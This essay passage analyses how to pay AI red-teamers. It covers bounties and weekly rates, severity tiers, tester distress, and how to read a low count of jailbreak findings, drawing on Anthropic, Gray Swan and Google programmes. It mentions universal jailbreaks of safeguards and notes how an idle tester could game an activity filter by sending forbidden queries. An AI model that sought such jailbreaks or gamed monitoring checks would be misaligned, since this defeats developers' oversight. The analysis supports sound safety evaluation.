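A tester's p also depends on the model. If there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious weakness, and a tester would find it 30% of the time, p is 15% and they take the bounty. If a better-defended model has only a 20% chance of such a weakness, p is 6% and the same tester takes the weekly rate. If testers start moving to weekly pay, that is weak evidence that they think the model is harder to break.

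This information can be expensive. A specialist with a 20% chance of success earns $5,000 a week on average from the bounty. If that person would have accepted $2,400, and the developer can verify that they are searching, the developer can get the same search for less than half the price by paying only the weekly rate. Adding the bounty makes sense only if it attracts people who wouldn't work for $2,400 or makes testers search harder.

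### Rivals, savings and confidence

A bounty paid only to the first finder is worth less to each tester when others are searching for the same weakness. Suppose ten equally fast testers search independently, each with a 20% chance of finding it. There is an 89% chance that at least one of them finds it, so each has an 8.9% chance of being first. This is below the 9.6% needed to make the bounty better than the weekly rate, so all ten should take the weekly rate, though each would choose the bounty if searching alone. Doubling the bounty to $50,000 lowers the threshold to 4.8%, and all ten would then choose the bounty.

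Most people also dislike the risk of working for nothing, especially if they have little saved. The table shows how this changes the threshold for someone who values each doubling of their savings equally.

| Tester's savings | Chance of success needed to prefer the bounty |
|---|---|
| Any amount, if they don't mind risk | 9.6% |
| $100,000 | 10.6% |
| $20,000 | 14.0% |
| $5,000 | 21.9% |

A tester with $5,000 and an 18% chance of success will take the weekly pay, while one with $100,000 and an 11% chance will take the bounty. A developer that assumes the testers who choose the bounty are better will be wrong about these two.

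Overconfidence has the opposite effect. Someone who thinks their chance of success is 15% when it is really 5% will choose the bounty and earn $1,250 on average, $1,150 less than the weekly rate.

### When the developer can't verify the hours

A tester who can idle unnoticed on weekly pay gains the full $2,400. If searching properly would cost them $1,000 in effort, they take the bounty only when p is above 3,400/25,000, or 13.6%. If it would cost $2,000, the threshold is 17.6%. The choice now depends on the cost of effort as well as confidence, and everyone who takes the weekly rate idles.

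Gottlieb and Moreira's one-contract theorem applies if evaluators lose nothing by idling, nobody minds risk, and each finding is either confirmed or not. In that case, the developer should drop the weekly rate and offer a single bounty. But the theorem also assumes that the developer benefits only from findings. A developer that wants to support a safety claim needs to know that competent people searched and found nothing, and it can't learn from a bounty alone how many people tried.

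If the developer keeps both options, a tester on weekly pay could pass a finding to a friend who has chosen the bounty, and the two could split the $25,000. The developer can reduce this temptation by also paying weekly testers for findings.

Anthropic's campaigns show how hard it is to measure searching. Participants reported their own hours, and some might have been using their access for other purposes. To estimate how much red-teaming took place, Cunningham and colleagues therefore counted queries only from people who had more than 5% of their queries blocked. This filter is sensible, because someone who never triggers a safeguard probably isn't testing it, but an idle tester who knew the rule could easily get past it by sending a few forbidden questions.

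### Who accepts work with harmful material?

Red-teamers may spend hours reading about violence, abuse or weapons. An hourly rate covers their time, but two people with the same skills may find the material very different to live with. Suppose a vendor pays $90 an hour for this work to three testers:

| | Other work pays | Distress is equivalent to | Net gain at $90 | Choice at $90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
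| Ana | $50 an hour | $10 an hour | $80 an hour | accepts |
| Ben | $50 an hour | $60 an hour | $30 an hour | refuses |
| Cara | $15 an hour | $60 an hour | $30 an hour | accepts |

Ana accepts because she is resilient and Cara accepts because she needs the money, but the vendor can't tell them apart. If the vendor raises the rate to $115, Ben accepts too, because he would now net $55. Higher pay therefore doesn't screen for resilience and can attract more of the people the work harms most.

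A menu could help here. If the vendor also guarantees ordinary work at $50 an hour, Cara will take that and Ana will stay with the harmful material. The menu works because distress lowers the value of only the harmful work. It fails if the ordinary work regularly runs out, or if people suspect they will lose later projects by choosing it.

People may not know how the material will affect them until they have read it, so the vendor should let them switch at any time and keep paying the higher rate until the end of the week. Switching then doesn't lower their rate that week, though a few people may switch early just to earn $90 for easier work.

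Bounties are harsher, since a tester who finds nothing bears the distress without any pay. In Gray Swan's contest, anyone who had earned less than $100 in total also went unpaid and had to carry the balance over to a later competition. A non-disclosure agreement can make the distress worse if testers believe it prevents them from talking to a friend or a doctor about what they have seen.

One objection is that no hourly premium can make up for lasting psychological harm, particularly if it appears after the contract has ended. That is a good reason to limit exposure and pay for support, but not to cut the premium, because the people who still did the work would suffer the same harm for less money. Recruiting only people who tolerate disturbing material could also lower severity ratings, if those people judge the material less harmful.

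### Severity tiers steer the search

A developer that wants serious findings can pay more for them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic raised rewards for universal jailbreaks in its later campaigns, cut them for attacks that worked on fewer questions, and added 5% for each especially detailed answer.

Google's bounties for ordinary software flaws provide the best evidence of how people respond to higher rewards. In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010, but left the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the six months after the change with the year and a half before it. Top-tier findings rose by an average of three a month, and reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. A smaller share of findings fell in one of the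 middle tiers.

Regular participants shifted their effort towards the top tier. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a few of them were unusually productive. There was no similar increase in Google's other programmes, which hadn't changed their rewards. Wang and colleagues still warn that something else might have caused part of the change. Higher rewards may also affect the search for jailbreaks differently from the search for software flaws.

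If testers respond similarly, middle-tier reports may drop after a change in rewards because people have stopped looking for those flaws, even if the model has just as many. A developer that compares its findings from year to year therefore has to account for what it was paying for each tier.

Severity is also open to dispute. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from "informational" to "critical". A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they couldn't get from existing tools, works on many tasks, takes little effort to turn into an attack, or is easy to discover. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The draft sets no rewards, but if a developer tied payment to the ratings, testers would have a financial reason to argue for high ratings and the developer for low ones. An independent judge would help, as in Gray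 Swan's contest, where experts from the UK institute decided appeals.

A dispute over severity can affect much more than one payment. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates the jailbreak as minor, because less capable models could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by then, so a count of top-tier findings would have been zero throughout the episode.

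### What a low count of findings proves

A successful attack is good evidence of a weakness, no matter how the developer paid for it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, reports that more than 400 people in a public contest made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. We can conclude that all 13 models had weaknesses without knowing how hard the average participant tried.

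A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious weakness, and that each careful tester, searching independently, has a 40% chance of finding it if it exists. The table shows how likely the weakness still is when no tester reports one.

| Who was supposed to search | Remaining chance of a weakness |
|---|---|
| One careful tester | 37.5% |
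| Ten careful testers | 0.6% |
| Ten testers, each with a 50% chance of having idled | 9.7% |
| Ten testers, with a 50% chance that all of them idled | 33.5% |

The last case could arise if the reward was so low that nobody thought it was worth trying. Ten reports of "no findings" would then be only slightly more reassuring than one from a careful tester. The same problem arises if all ten testers are careful but try the same ideas.

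Anthropic's latest system withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. If every hour had the same chance of success, the true rate could still be as high as about one universal jailbreak every 570 hours, at 95% confidence. An hour of one tester's work also isn't equivalent to an hour of another's. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries to an earlier version of the system, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

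Contest rules can exclude attackers who rely on automated tools. Gray Swan's 2025 contest banned automation, while the UK institute's red team used automated tools against a chatbot in one test that The Star describes. A low success rate among people typing by hand is weak evidence of what a well-equipped team could do.

Low pay can exclude good testers as well. METR had a similar problem when it measured how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. Its second study paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first, and randomly banned AI on some tasks. More programmers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR (2026) thinks the ban was the main cause and the lower pay probably contributed. It concluded that the study probably underestimated the benefits of AI because it missed the people and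 tasks that gained the most.

A developer that cuts its red-teaming bounty may lose its best attackers and report fewer findings, which makes the model look safer. Anyone who cites a low count should therefore publish the reward, the entry requirements, how many people actively searched and roughly how long they spent. Comparisons with an older model are also useful. Bounty participants found four universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's previous generation of safeguards, which shows that the programme could attract capable people. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic later changed the rewards and half of the questions.

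A developer could check its testers more directly by planting a weakness for them to find, much as it uses golden questions to check annotators. Suppose it gives 20 randomly chosen testers a version of the model with a known weakness, and 20 others the real model. If 12 of the first group find the planted weakness, there is almost no chance that all 20 in the second group would miss one that was equally easy to find. If only two of the first group find it, that chance is about 12%. The planted weakness has to be realistic, because even careless testers would find an obvious one.

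When a developer plants a weakness for testers to find, weekly pay works better than large bounties. With a bounty of $25,000 for each success, the developer would pay $300,000 to the 12 people who found the planted weakness and learn nothing new about the real model. Paying all 40 testers $2,400 each would cost $96,000, whatever they found.
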